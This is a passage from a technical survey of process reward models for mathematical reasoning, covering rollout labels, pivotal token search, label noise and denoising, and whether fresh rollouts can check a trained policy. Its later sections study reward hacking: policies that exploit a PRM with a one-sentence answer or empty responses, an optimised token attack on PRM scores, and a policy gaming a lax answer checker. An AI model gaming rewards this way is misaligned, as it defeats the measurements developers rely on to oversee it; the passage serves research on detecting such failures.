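Another of their checks doesn't separate a critical step's effect from the success rate after it. On 100 tasks from BabyAI and a maze game, an untrained agent succeeded more often when it started just after a critical step than when it started from the beginning. Scores rose from 54.8 to 76.4 in BabyAI and from 18 to 44 in the maze. But the agent that started later also benefited from every ordinary step the expert had already taken. Isolating the critical step's effect would have required comparing starts just before and just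 after it.

The factor of 1 − q may be useful for choosing training examples. An agent gains little from imitating a step it already takes 90% of the time, however essential the step is, and the step's small advantage reflects this. Chen and colleagues describe critical steps as ones that are hard for the base model to generate. The factor is unhelpful for diagnosis, because a step can explain an answer even if the model nearly always writes it.

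### Pivotal tokens

Microsoft used a finer-grained version of the same idea to train phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes pivotal token search, which looks for individual tokens that sharply change the chance of success. The search estimates the success rate at the start and end of a solution by sampling completions from each point and checking their answers. If the two rates differ by at least a chosen threshold, it splits the solution and tests each part in the same way. It stops splitting a part when the difference across it is below the threshold or the part is a single token.

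In one illustration, GPT-4o works on a MATH problem that it solves 31% of the time. The chance of success is estimated from 529 rollouts after each token, and tokens that change it by at least 0.2 are marked. Two of the marked tokens show how fragile the solution was. Success became likely after the model wrote "negative", a token it had given a probability of 0.31. It later wrote "(a", which had a probability of 0.12, and put the solution at risk again. With 529 rollouts per estimate, the standard error of a difference is at most 0.03, so a change of 0.2 is much larger than the sampling error.

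For tokens, the link between advantage and contrast is exact, because whether two tokens differ doesn't depend on a judgement about meaning, and q is the probability the model assigns to the token. Contrast can't exceed 1, so advantage can't exceed 1 − q. With a threshold of 0.2, the search can never mark a token that the model chooses more than 80% of the time, even if every alternative would lead to failure.

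The search can also miss changes that cancel out. If the success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and later falls back to 0.35, the start and end differ by only 0.05, so the search stops immediately. Abdin and colleagues note that it finds every pivotal token only if the success rate moves mostly in one direction. They also claim that every token it finds is pivotal, which is true only if the success rates are accurate.

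For training, Phi-4's developers paired a token that raised the chance of success with one that lowered it, both following the same prefix. They used problems with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, since pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. Both tokens could come from rollouts the search had already run. Phi-4 then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to choose the preferred option. The rejected token was often not a mistake. In one algebra problem, two ways of clearing the denominators were equally valid, but the model succeeded more often with one.

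This training stage used about 250,000 examples, including a small amount of other data. It raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% on MATH and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A different DPO stage, in which GPT-4o compared whole responses, reached 77.6% on MATH and 52.4% on GPQA when used without the pivotal pairs. The two stages used different prompts and amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of targeting single tokens.

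The table compares the sampling error of a difference in these methods with that of the 100-rollout diagnostic, assuming a success rate of 0.5.

| Work | Difference measured | Source of the rollouts | Rollouts per prefix | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* | After the step minus before it | Policy in training | 3 | 0.41 |
| Chen and colleagues | Rise of more than 0.1 between steps | Agent continuing an expert's run | 5 | 0.32 |
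| Setlur and colleagues | Progress under a prover | Base policy, converted to Best-of-4 | 20 | 0.16, before training and conversion |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Shift in answers against alternatives | Model under study | 100 | 0.07, if all replacements are usable |
| Abdin and colleagues | Absolute change at one token | GPT-4o in the illustration | 529 | 0.03 |

### Letting the model find the step

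Newer methods save rollouts by having the model choose which step to resample from. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, describes one in which the model identifies the step it suspects is faulty in its own failed solution, returns to that point, samples several new continuations and learns from their rewards. This consistently outperformed both returning to a randomly chosen step and GRPO, a common method that gives every token in a solution the same credit. Because the continuations all start from the same prefix, differences in their rewards come from what the model wrote after it. But the continuations can also differ in many later steps, so one success doesn't show that replacing the suspected step caused it.

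*InT* (2026) has the model compare its solution with a human-written reference solution, find its error and propose a single corrected step. Because the model can see the reference, it may propose a step that it would almost never have written unaided. The correction can be an excellent training example, but comparing it with the original step doesn't measure how the original compares with the alternatives the model would write on its own.

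## Why rollout success is not the same as a correct step

A rollout label shows how often a completer reaches the right answer from a given step. Treating it as a measure of whether the step is correct leads to two kinds of error. A wrong step can get a high label (a false positive) if the completer repairs the mistake or reaches the right answer through further flawed reasoning. A correct step can get a low label (a false negative) if the completer makes a mistake later.

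Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the first in *Athena*. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares, x² and y², that differ by 133. A solution correctly writes (x + y)(x − y) = 133 but then claims that 133 is 13 × 10. A strong completer finds that these factors would make x and y fractions, tries other pairs and gets the right answer, 205. A weak completer continues with 13 and 10 and gets a wrong answer. The same false step therefore counts as correct with the strong completer and wrong with the weak one.

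A PRM trained on the labels can learn both errors. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues show such a PRM that gave 89 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The same PRM gave only 40 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23.

More rollouts don't fix either error. Suppose a correct step in a hard problem has a value of 0.2, and a wrong step in an easy problem has a value of 0.6. With unlimited rollouts, the soft labels converge to those values, so the wrong step still ranks higher, and both hard labels become 1. A stricter threshold doesn't help either, because any threshold that passes the correct step also passes the wrong one.

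### Labels from rollouts, a judge and people

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared PRMs trained on labels from different sources. For the rollout labels, they used Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters to sample six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems. They then ran eight rollouts from each step, using a model the same size as the one that generated the solution, and dropped every step after the first one labelled 0.

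They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, whose 3,400 solutions range from grade-school to olympiad problems. Its F1 score combines two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here a_flawed is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first wrong step, and a_correct is the share of fully correct solutions that it accepts. A PRM that accepts every solution scores zero. The figures below are F1 scores on a 0 to 100 scale, averaged over the benchmark's four problem sets.

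A PRM trained on 860,000 examples with rollout labels scored 40.1. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model prompted to check each step, labeled the same examples, the resulting PRM scored 46.5. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5 with only 264,000 examples. The first two PRMs differ only in the source of their labels. The human result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K. However, those solutions cover only MATH problems, and the PRM trained on them still did better on olympiad problems.

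Zhang and colleagues then kept only the examples in which the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% remained, and the PRM trained on them scored 46.3. This was six points higher than the PRM trained on all the rollout data, and it matched the PRM trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

In a larger experiment, PRMs trained on 3 million unfiltered examples scored 40.2 with either hard or soft labels. After filtering cut the set to 1.5 million, hard labels led to a score of 66.5 and soft labels to only 49.3. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction the PRM has to learn. Filtering can't fix this, because a soft label still records the completer's chance of success, whereas a hard label that survives filtering matches the judge's verdict on the step. If a completer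 reaches the right answer only half the time from a correct step, the soft label stays at 0.5 even though the judge finds no error.

Filtering added 26 points to the hard-label score here but only six in the smaller experiment, and the reason is less clear. About four times as many examples remained after filtering here, but the experiments don't show whether that explains the difference. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which also used filtered hard labels, scored 73.5, while the judge scored 61.2. The rollouts probably supplied information about errors that the judge lacked, though part of the PRM's advantage may come from starting with a model specialised in mathematics.

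Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce false positives in the 3 million unfiltered examples by counting a step as correct only if its success rate over eight rollouts exceeded a threshold. The score was 40.2 at thresholds of 0 and 1/8, 36.6 at 4/8 and 29.5 at 7/8. They recommend counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeds.

This seems to conflict with work on multimodal PRMs by Li and colleagues, whose mathematical model of the labels implies that positive labels are less reliable when fewer rollouts succeed. But less reliable labels can still be mostly right. Changing them to negative improves the data only if more than half are wrong, and on hard problems many of them will belong to correct steps from which the completer rarely reached the right answer. Li and colleagues selected other examples instead, so they didn't have to guess which labels were wrong.

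### Whether stronger completers give better labels

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. It was highest for two models specialised in mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%.

Agreement rates don't show a shift between the two kinds of error. The paper also gives an F1 score for the labels. If that score is for detecting wrong steps, we can combine it with the agreement rate to calculate how many steps of each kind were labeled correctly. If it were for detecting correct steps, it would be hard to reconcile with the effect of the paper's filter, described below. The counts in the table are calculated this way, per 100 test steps.

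| Completer | Wrong steps labelled wrong | Correct steps labelled correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40 | 26 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 34 | 32 | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21 | 40 | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 22 | 41 | 63.1% |

The largest model labelled 15 more correct steps correctly than the smallest did, but missed 18 more wrong ones. These changes nearly cancel, so agreement barely changes. We would expect this if a stronger completer reaches the right answer more often from correct steps and also recovers from more wrong ones.

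Applying the same arithmetic to all the published results implies that between about 45% and 60% of the test steps were wrong. Giving every step the more common label would therefore have matched the human labels at least half the time, so agreement of 61% to 67% is a weak result.

*Math-Shepherd* found that larger completers label steps better, but under different conditions. Its 160 steps came from grade-school problems, and its completers were LLaMA2 models trained on worked solutions, which probably seldom went back to revise a step. In that setting, a weak completer's main fault would be failing after correct steps, and a larger model fails less. On harder problems, with newer models that correct themselves, extra ability also adds false positives. *Math-Shepherd* also compared sizes by a different measure, the cross-entropy of soft labels. Xie and colleagues' results point more to size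 having little effect than to it being harmful. The two instruction-tuned math models both reached 66.5%, and the general models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1%.

*Athena*'s results are closer to *Math-Shepherd*'s, even though *Athena* also used PRM800K. On steps from 50 problems, Wang, Liu and colleagues found 78.2% agreement with human labels for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 83.4% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Their higher figures may reflect an easier mix of steps, because correct steps outnumber wrong ones in PRM800K as a whole. For example, a completer that gave the right label to 90% of correct steps and 55% of wrong ones would agree with people on about 85% of steps if 85% of them were correct, but on only 72.5% if half were.

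When both of *Athena*'s completers gave a step the same label, it matched the human label 94.1% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the match rate would be 94.7%, and they would agree on about 69% of steps. The completers therefore seem to have made largely different mistakes, as one would hope from pairing a model that often fails to finish from a correct step with one that often repairs a wrong step. Checking for agreement still misses any mistake that both make.

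Completers often label the same step differently, and this disagreement can be measured without human labels. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two completers of similar size, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, label the steps of 1,000 long solutions. The two gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower in solutions with more steps. The solutions came from a model trained to reflect on and correct its work. If a completer can recover from almost any mistake, a wrong step barely lowers the completer's chance of success, so the label carries little information about whether the step is correct.

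### Discounting repaired mistakes

Xie and colleagues treat the two errors separately. To reduce false positives, they use a language model to check each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If there is one, they count the rollout as a failure for the labelled step. In the 133 problem, the strong completer's answer of 205 would no longer count in favour of the claim that 133 is 13 × 10.

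The filter doesn't need a model stronger than the completer. For the training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the rollouts and the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged them. On the PRM800K test steps, the filter raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%. By the same calculation as in the table, the number of wrong steps labelled wrong rose from 34 to 41 per 100 steps, while the number of correct steps labelled correct fell from 32 to 28. The filter therefore removed more false positives than it added false negatives. It can't catch a rollout that reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

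Iterative relabelling addresses the false negatives. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels and have it score the same steps. If the score differs from the current label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and they train again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. A step with label 0 and a score of 0.85 gets a new label of 0.85 in the first round, while a step with label 1 and a score of 0.85 keeps its label until the third round.

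Relabelling can work because a PRM learns from many similar steps at once. If the completer happened to fail after one correct conversion from base 3 but succeeded after most others, the wrong label stands out. But if the completer nearly always fixes a certain kind of mistake without comment, the PRM will learn to score that mistake as correct, and relabelling will leave the wrong labels in place.

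The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 after relabelling. The 44.3 may be too low, since applying the benchmark's formula to the accuracies published beside it gives about 47. Using 47 would change how much of the 27-point gain came from each stage, but not the total.

### Using the completer's own success rate

*SCAN*, which Ding, Shi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, examines where the errors occur. They ran eight rollouts per step on ProcessBench with four open models, then compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the first error marked by human annotators. They also measured each model's success rate over 16 attempts at the whole problem. This rate, which they called self-confidence, estimates the value of the problem before any steps are taken.

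When the rollouts placed the error too early, the completer usually had low self-confidence. These cases are false negatives on hard problems. When the rollouts placed the error too late, self-confidence was mostly high for the Qwen model, which is better at repairing mistakes, but more evenly spread for Llama. On problems with high self-confidence, the rollouts usually came close to the true error but tended to place it slightly late. Overall, 51.8% of the labels were wrong with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These percentages appear to be per solution, so they aren't comparable with Xie and colleagues' per-step figures.

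The remedy begins with selection. Ding and colleagues keep problems on which the completer has high self-confidence. They treat solutions with right answers as correct throughout and run rollouts only on those with wrong answers, stopping at the first step that gets no successes. That step gets label 0. Because the true error is often slightly earlier, the two steps before it get a soft label:

$$y = \min\left(\frac{K/N}{\text{self-confidence}},\; 1\right)$$

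Suppose self-confidence is 0.8 and all rollouts from step 7 fail. If three of eight rollouts succeed from step 5 and one of eight from step 6, dividing these success rates by self-confidence gives labels of 0.47 and 0.16. The earlier steps, 1 to 4, get label 1. The division is meant to make labels from strong and weak completers comparable. EpicPRM's test uses the same ratio with a cut-off of one half.

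On ProcessBench, the method reduced the share of wrong labels to 29.4% for the Qwen model and 19.1% for Llama, without needing a stronger model. A completer with 1.5 billion parameters labelled the first dataset of 101,000 examples, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on it scored 56.8. Adding 97,000 examples from two other small completers raised the score to 59.1. The 39.2-point improvement claimed in the abstract is the difference between 59.1 and the 19.9 that the PRM's starting model scored when prompted to find errors, so it does not measure how much the denoising added.

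Both denoising methods match or exceed the average F1 of 56.5 from human labels, but the averages don't show their weakness on hard problems. The table compares PRMs built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics models, using the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench. All figures except the average F1 are percentages.

| Training labels | GSM8K: first errors found | GSM8K: correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
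|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* rollouts | 46.4 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, rollouts | 33.2 | 92.7 | 12.9 | 54.6 | 30.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, filtered and relabelled | 65.5 | 95.1 | 32.9 | 61.9 | 57.4 |
| *SCAN*, larger dataset | 72.9 | 90.7 | 37.8 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
| PRM800K human labels | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.1 | 56.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, rollouts and judge agree | 72.0 | 96.4 | 55.2 | 83.0 | 73.5 |

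The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels marked nearly everything on Omni-MATH as correct. The two denoised PRMs found more errors there than the PRM trained on human labels, but they rejected 38% and 47% of fully correct solutions, compared with 14% for the human-label PRM. Their higher average score comes from the easier sets. Filtering by agreement with a large judge worked well for both finding errors and accepting correct solutions.

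*SCAN* also leaves false positives in solutions with right answers, because it accepts every step in them as correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these mistakes go undetected. In a small check of 60 errors, their PRM correctly handled 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors.

### When value is the right target

All these corrections make sense only if a label should measure correctness. Value is a better target for deciding which partial solution to continue, because all that matters is whether the model will reach the right answer. A step with an error that the model reliably fixes is a better choice than a correct first step towards a proof that the model can't finish.

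*Math-Shepherd* bases its definition of step quality on the idea that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a growing body of work that learns value functions from rollouts and uses them to guide a model's generation, for example in beam search. For search and reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues base their reward on how a step changes the chance of success. If a label is meant to estimate the chance of success, a high label on a mistake that the model later repairs is accurate, and calling it noise confuses estimating a step's value with judging its correctness. Removing self-corrected rollouts would then push the label below the step's true value for any policy that corrects itself.

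A low ProcessBench score therefore doesn't show that a PRM is bad at guiding search. Zhang and colleagues' rollout-trained PRM chose correct final answers slightly more often than the one trained on human labels. Cleaner labels can still help a PRM choose answers. When Xie and colleagues used their PRMs to pick among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 74.7% with the filter and 75.9% after relabelling, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%). One possible reason is that a different model had supplied the rollouts, so the original labels weren't accurate values for the 14-billion-parameter policy either. A step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues from it, so correctness labels may transfer better to a new policy.

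The defence covers only the difference between value and correctness. Sampling error is noise whether the estimate is read as value or as correctness, and so is a mismatch between the completer and the policy that will continue the solution. The defence also doesn't help a developer who wants to find mistakes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on step labels scored 56.6 on ProcessBench, while a value model trained on final outcomes scored 37.6.

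A PRM can also estimate the two quantities separately. The PRM in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) first estimates whether a step contains either of two types of error, one of which is contradicting the question or an earlier step. It then uses those estimates to predict a reward for how well the step advances the solution.

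## Whether the training estimator can check what it trained

The case for using fresh rollouts to check a policy, after a PRM built from rollout labels has helped to train it, rests on four premises:

1. Fresh rollouts, in a number fixed beforehand, give an unbiased estimate of the current policy's step value.
2. Training does not change what the estimator measures.
3. A high step value, or a large effect on the answer, shows that the reasoning is sound.
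4. Agreement between the PRM's scores and fresh rollouts is further evidence that high-value steps are sound.

Premises 1 and 2 hold under certain conditions. Premise 3 is false, and the agreement in premise 4 shows only that the PRM fits its training target well.

### What stays valid after training

Premise 1 holds only if the developer chooses the prefix before seeing the rollouts used to estimate its value. The current policy must also generate the completions, with the same temperature and prompt it will have in use.

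Premise 2 holds because the definition of step value stays the same. But if the completer is always the current policy, training replaces it, and a comparison of values before and after mixes two changes. Write V_old and V_new for average step values when the old or the new policy completes the solution. Then

$$V_{\text{new}}(\text{new steps}) - V_{\text{old}}(\text{old steps}) = \big[V_{\text{new}}(\text{new steps}) - V_{\text{old}}(\text{new steps})\big] + \big[V_{\text{old}}(\text{new steps}) - V_{\text{old}}(\text{old steps})\big]$$

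The first bracket is the change in the policy's ability to finish from the same steps, and the second is the change in the steps themselves. In a hypothetical example, the old policy succeeds 50% of the time from its own steps and 45% of the time from the new policy's steps, while the new policy succeeds 80% of the time from its own. Average step value has risen by 0.30 entirely because of better finishing, since the new steps are slightly less useful to the old policy than its own were.

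A developer needs a saved copy of the old policy to measure the second bracket. Even then the result is hard to interpret, since the old policy may do badly from the new steps only because it would never have written them.

### Why a high value does not show sound reasoning

Training can raise the value of a wrong step without making it any less wrong. If a policy recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards, fresh rollouts will correctly show the step's value rising from 0.3 to 0.9.

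A large effect on the answer is no better as evidence. Suppose the prompt for the pencil problem accidentally includes the answer key, and the policy writes, "The key gives 43, so I will use that." The chance of success might jump from 0.3 to 1, an advantage few steps could exceed, even though the step contains no arithmetic.

Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are rare on easy problems but common on hard ones. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly selected some with right answers and checked the reasoning by hand. They found errors in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. All of the checked solutions, including the flawed ones, have a final step value of 1.

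The same rates suggest that a successful rollout may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. If rollouts on Omni-MATH problems contain errors as often as whole solutions do, one or two of four successful rollouts from a step will have done so. The true rate could be different because a rollout starts from a partial solution and has fewer steps where it can go wrong.

### What agreement with the PRM shows

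Soft-label training pushes a PRM's scores towards the same step values that fresh rollouts estimate. If the two agree, the PRM has learned its target, but their agreement doesn't show whether that target tracks correctness.

Suppose 70% of a policy's steps are correct, and 90% of the correct steps and half of the wrong ones have high values. Then 81% of the high-value steps are correct. A PRM that has learned step value perfectly gives high scores to exactly the same steps, so using it as a second check leaves the figure at 81%. A second check with the same error rates but unrelated errors would raise it to 88%.

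Disagreement is more informative than agreement, provided the PRM's score and the fresh estimate measure the same quantity. As shown earlier, a PRM trained on hard labels from eight rollouts should score a step with a value of 0.2 at about 0.83. A developer who compared that score with a fresh success rate of 0.2 would see a large gap even though the PRM had learned its labels correctly. Even a perfect PRM trained on soft labels will differ somewhat from fresh estimates, because the estimates have sampling error.

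### New samples and new completers

A check can be independent of training in four ways. It can use new samples, a different completer, or a different criterion of success, or it can measure a quantity that training has not pushed the policy to increase. Running fresh rollouts guarantees only that the samples are new.

New samples do matter, because the selection bias described earlier for search trees also affects differences between steps. Suppose 20 steps each have a true value of 0.5 before and after, and each of these values is estimated from its own eight rollouts. The largest apparent gain among the 20 steps then averages 0.46 (the normal approximation gives 0.47). In 54% of such searches, at least one step appears to raise the success rate by 0.5 or more. Estimating the chosen step's gain again from new rollouts removes the bias. The same effect distorts a PRM's apparent accuracy,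 since a PRM that had memorised its training labels, including their random errors, would match them exactly and do worse on new rollouts.

The comparisons of completers in the previous section suggest that a different completer can expose mistakes that only one model corrects. But when two completers give a step different labels, the disagreement doesn't establish which label is right.

The trained policy is a poor choice for a second completer. It may have started as a copy of the labelling model, and training has given it many chances to practise recovering from errors that were labelled as correct steps.

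### The same criterion twice

Best-of-N tests a PRM on new problems and new solutions, but it uses the same criterion of success as the rollouts, a right final answer, so it is only partly an outside test. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a test that uses a different criterion. They measured how often each PRM detected the error in ProcessBench solutions that have the right answer but wrong reasoning.

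The PRMs come from the comparison of label sources in the previous section. The Best-of-8 column gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks when the PRM selects one of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | Flawed solutions with right answers detected |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* rollouts | 64.3 | 3.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' rollouts | 65.9 | 22.2 |
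| Judge model | 65.3 | 26.2 |
| PRM800K human labels | 64.9 | 38.2 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Of the three, the team's own rollout labels gave the best results on Best-of-8 and the worst results at detecting flawed reasoning behind a right answer. Zhang and colleagues call the two trends completely opposite, which is too strong, because the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data came last on both. The Best-of-8 differences are also small, with only 1.6 points between the best and the worst, and a majority vote (66.2) beat all four. The 16-point gap in detection is harder to dismiss.

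Part of the reversal arises because Best-of-8 checks only the final answer. If a PRM correctly gives a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, it may select another solution whose answer is wrong, which counts as a failure. A PRM that misses the fault can select the first solution, which counts as a success. A PRM can still do well on both criteria. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team released, trained on labels where rollouts and judge agreed, scored 67.6 on Best-of-8 and was also far better than these four at finding errors.

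The rollout-trained PRMs did best when only the last step's score was used. Zhang and colleagues normally multiplied the step scores together. Switching to the last score raised the PRM trained on their 860,000 rollout-labelled examples from 65.9 to 66.7, enough to beat the majority vote, while the PRM trained on human labels slipped from 64.9 to 64.7. A prefix's value already accounts for everything written so far, so multiplying values counts the same information repeatedly, and the last value draws on the most text. However, using only the last score makes a PRM function as an ORM.

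Some PRMs drift in that direction even when every step counts. For four open PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s own, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When solutions are ranked by the product or the minimum of their step scores, as is common, the lowest-scoring step has the most influence on which one is chosen. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to developing PRMs to do well on Best-of-N. Rollout labels can't be the whole cause, because the share was only about 10% for the PRM that the team trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data, compared with about 27% for the one trained on human labels. A low final score can also be correct, since the last step of a solution with a wrong answer has a value of zero.

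### The PRM after the policy has changed

A PRM learns from solutions produced by particular models, and reinforcement learning then changes the solutions the policy produces. *Math-Shepherd* includes a rare before-and-after test of this. Wang and colleagues used a PRM built on Mistral-7B to train a Mistral-7B policy. Before and after this training, they used the PRM to choose among 256 of the policy's solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three sets of samples.

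| How the answer was chosen | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1 | 42.3 | 83.9 | 87.4 |
| ORM | 36.4 | 41.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| PRM | 37.3 | 41.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Vote weighted by PRM score | 38.3 | 43.5 | 86.3 | 89.1 |

On MATH500, the PRM went from 2.2 points ahead of the majority vote to 1.2 points behind it. On GSM8K it stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. The MATH500 deficit is only six problems out of 500, so it could be due to chance on its own. The ORM's lead over the vote also shrank on both datasets, which makes a real decline more likely.

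Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy. This could be because the policy had learned to produce whatever the PRM scored highly, so the PRM's scores no longer separated its good solutions from its bad ones. That doesn't easily explain the ORM's decline, because the policy was optimised against the PRM and never against the ORM. Both models may have been less accurate on solutions unlike those they had learned from, or their shared training data may have led them to make the same errors. The vote had also become harder to beat, having gained 7.2 points on MATH500.

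The PRM was still useful, since weighting the vote by its scores added 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.7 on GSM8K after training. The training estimator is the right tool for checking whether an old PRM still estimates value for a new policy, because a developer can compare the PRM's scores with fresh rollouts from that policy.

### Exploiting the PRM

During reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to write text that the PRM scores highly but that doesn't lead to right answers, which is called reward hacking. Fresh rollouts can expose it because they measure how often the policy goes on to answer correctly, without using the PRM's score.

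A policy can earn more reward from a PRM trained on rollouts while getting worse at its task. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM learned from average success over 10,000 runs by the current policy. After 400 training steps, the policy's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its reward from the PRM kept rising.

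Choudhury then trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them. All their scores rose together. The PRMs were trained on different samples but shared a completer and a success criterion, and new samples alone did not reveal the problem.

Measuring the success rate did reveal the problem. Choudhury considers this measurement hard to do at scale and leaves open how to detect the problem without it. By a rough calculation, about 400 attempts before and 400 after would measure a fall from 82% to 70% with a standard error of three percentage points. Those 800 attempts are few compared with 10,000 training runs, but the total grows if a developer repeats the test throughout training. Choudhury's main remedy was to stop, collect new rollouts from the improved policy, train a new PRM on them and continue. Over three rounds,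 success on new games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%.

The failure was more complete in mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. With the first of the two PRMs they tried, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model whose score is meant to be a probability of success, the policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. Counting the policy's correct answers would have immediately shown that the score was wrong.

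To see what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the policy's solutions to the following year's problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the policy before training. They conclude that style accounts for 43% of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but accuracy was so low that this part can hardly reflect better mathematics. It may come from content that looks elaborate but is wrong.

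The second PRM was the released Qwen model that scores well on ProcessBench. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The PRM scores steps on whether they contain errors, and this sentence contains none, so a rule that rewards a solution by its lowest step score gives it the maximum reward. A human judge asked only whether each step was correct would have to pass it too. Rollouts would do better here, because they would show that the sentence leads to no right answers.

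The policy in these experiments could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so it had few right answers to learn from, and exploiting the PRM was the easiest way to raise its reward. A stronger policy on suitable problems might take longer to go wrong. But the results do undermine testing a PRM in advance by searching for text that inflates its scores. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The attack raised the small Skywork PRM's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. It slightly lowered the Qwen PRM's score, even though the Qwen PRM collapsed fastest in reinforcement learning.

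Different training data can change the exploit without removing it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-7B policy learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly. This started much later with a PRM trained without step labels than with a supervised one. To find out why, the researchers kept the supervised training procedure but replaced its labels with ones that followed the pattern the unsupervised PRM had learned. The empty responses disappeared, but the policy began to put its whole solution into one long step, so the PRM presumably gave it only one score.

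### Exploiting the answer check

Fresh rollouts can't expose a policy that exploits the answer checker. Suppose the checker accepts any response whose last line contains the right number, and the policy learns to end with "41, 42, 43, 44". Every rollout on the pencil problem then passes. The step value is 1, which is the true probability that the checker accepts the answer, and more rollouts only make the estimate more precise. Best-of-N with the same checker would also show high accuracy.

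Collecting new rollouts and retraining the PRM, which worked for Choudhury, would make this worse. Steps that lead to the list would get the highest possible labels, and training against the new PRM would make the policy write more of them. The PRM's scores, the rollouts and the measured accuracy can therefore all agree after the policy has stopped solving problems, and a developer would need a stricter checker or a person reading the answers to notice.

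Flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer is a milder form of the same problem, and it can happen even when the checker works as designed.

### Training on a measure of faithfulness

The same difficulty arises when developers train on a diagnostic. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to make a model's written reasoning reveal what its answer depends on. They add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and record the model's reasoning and answer. They also record its answer without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts the answer the first model gave without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads the simulator to predict correctly.

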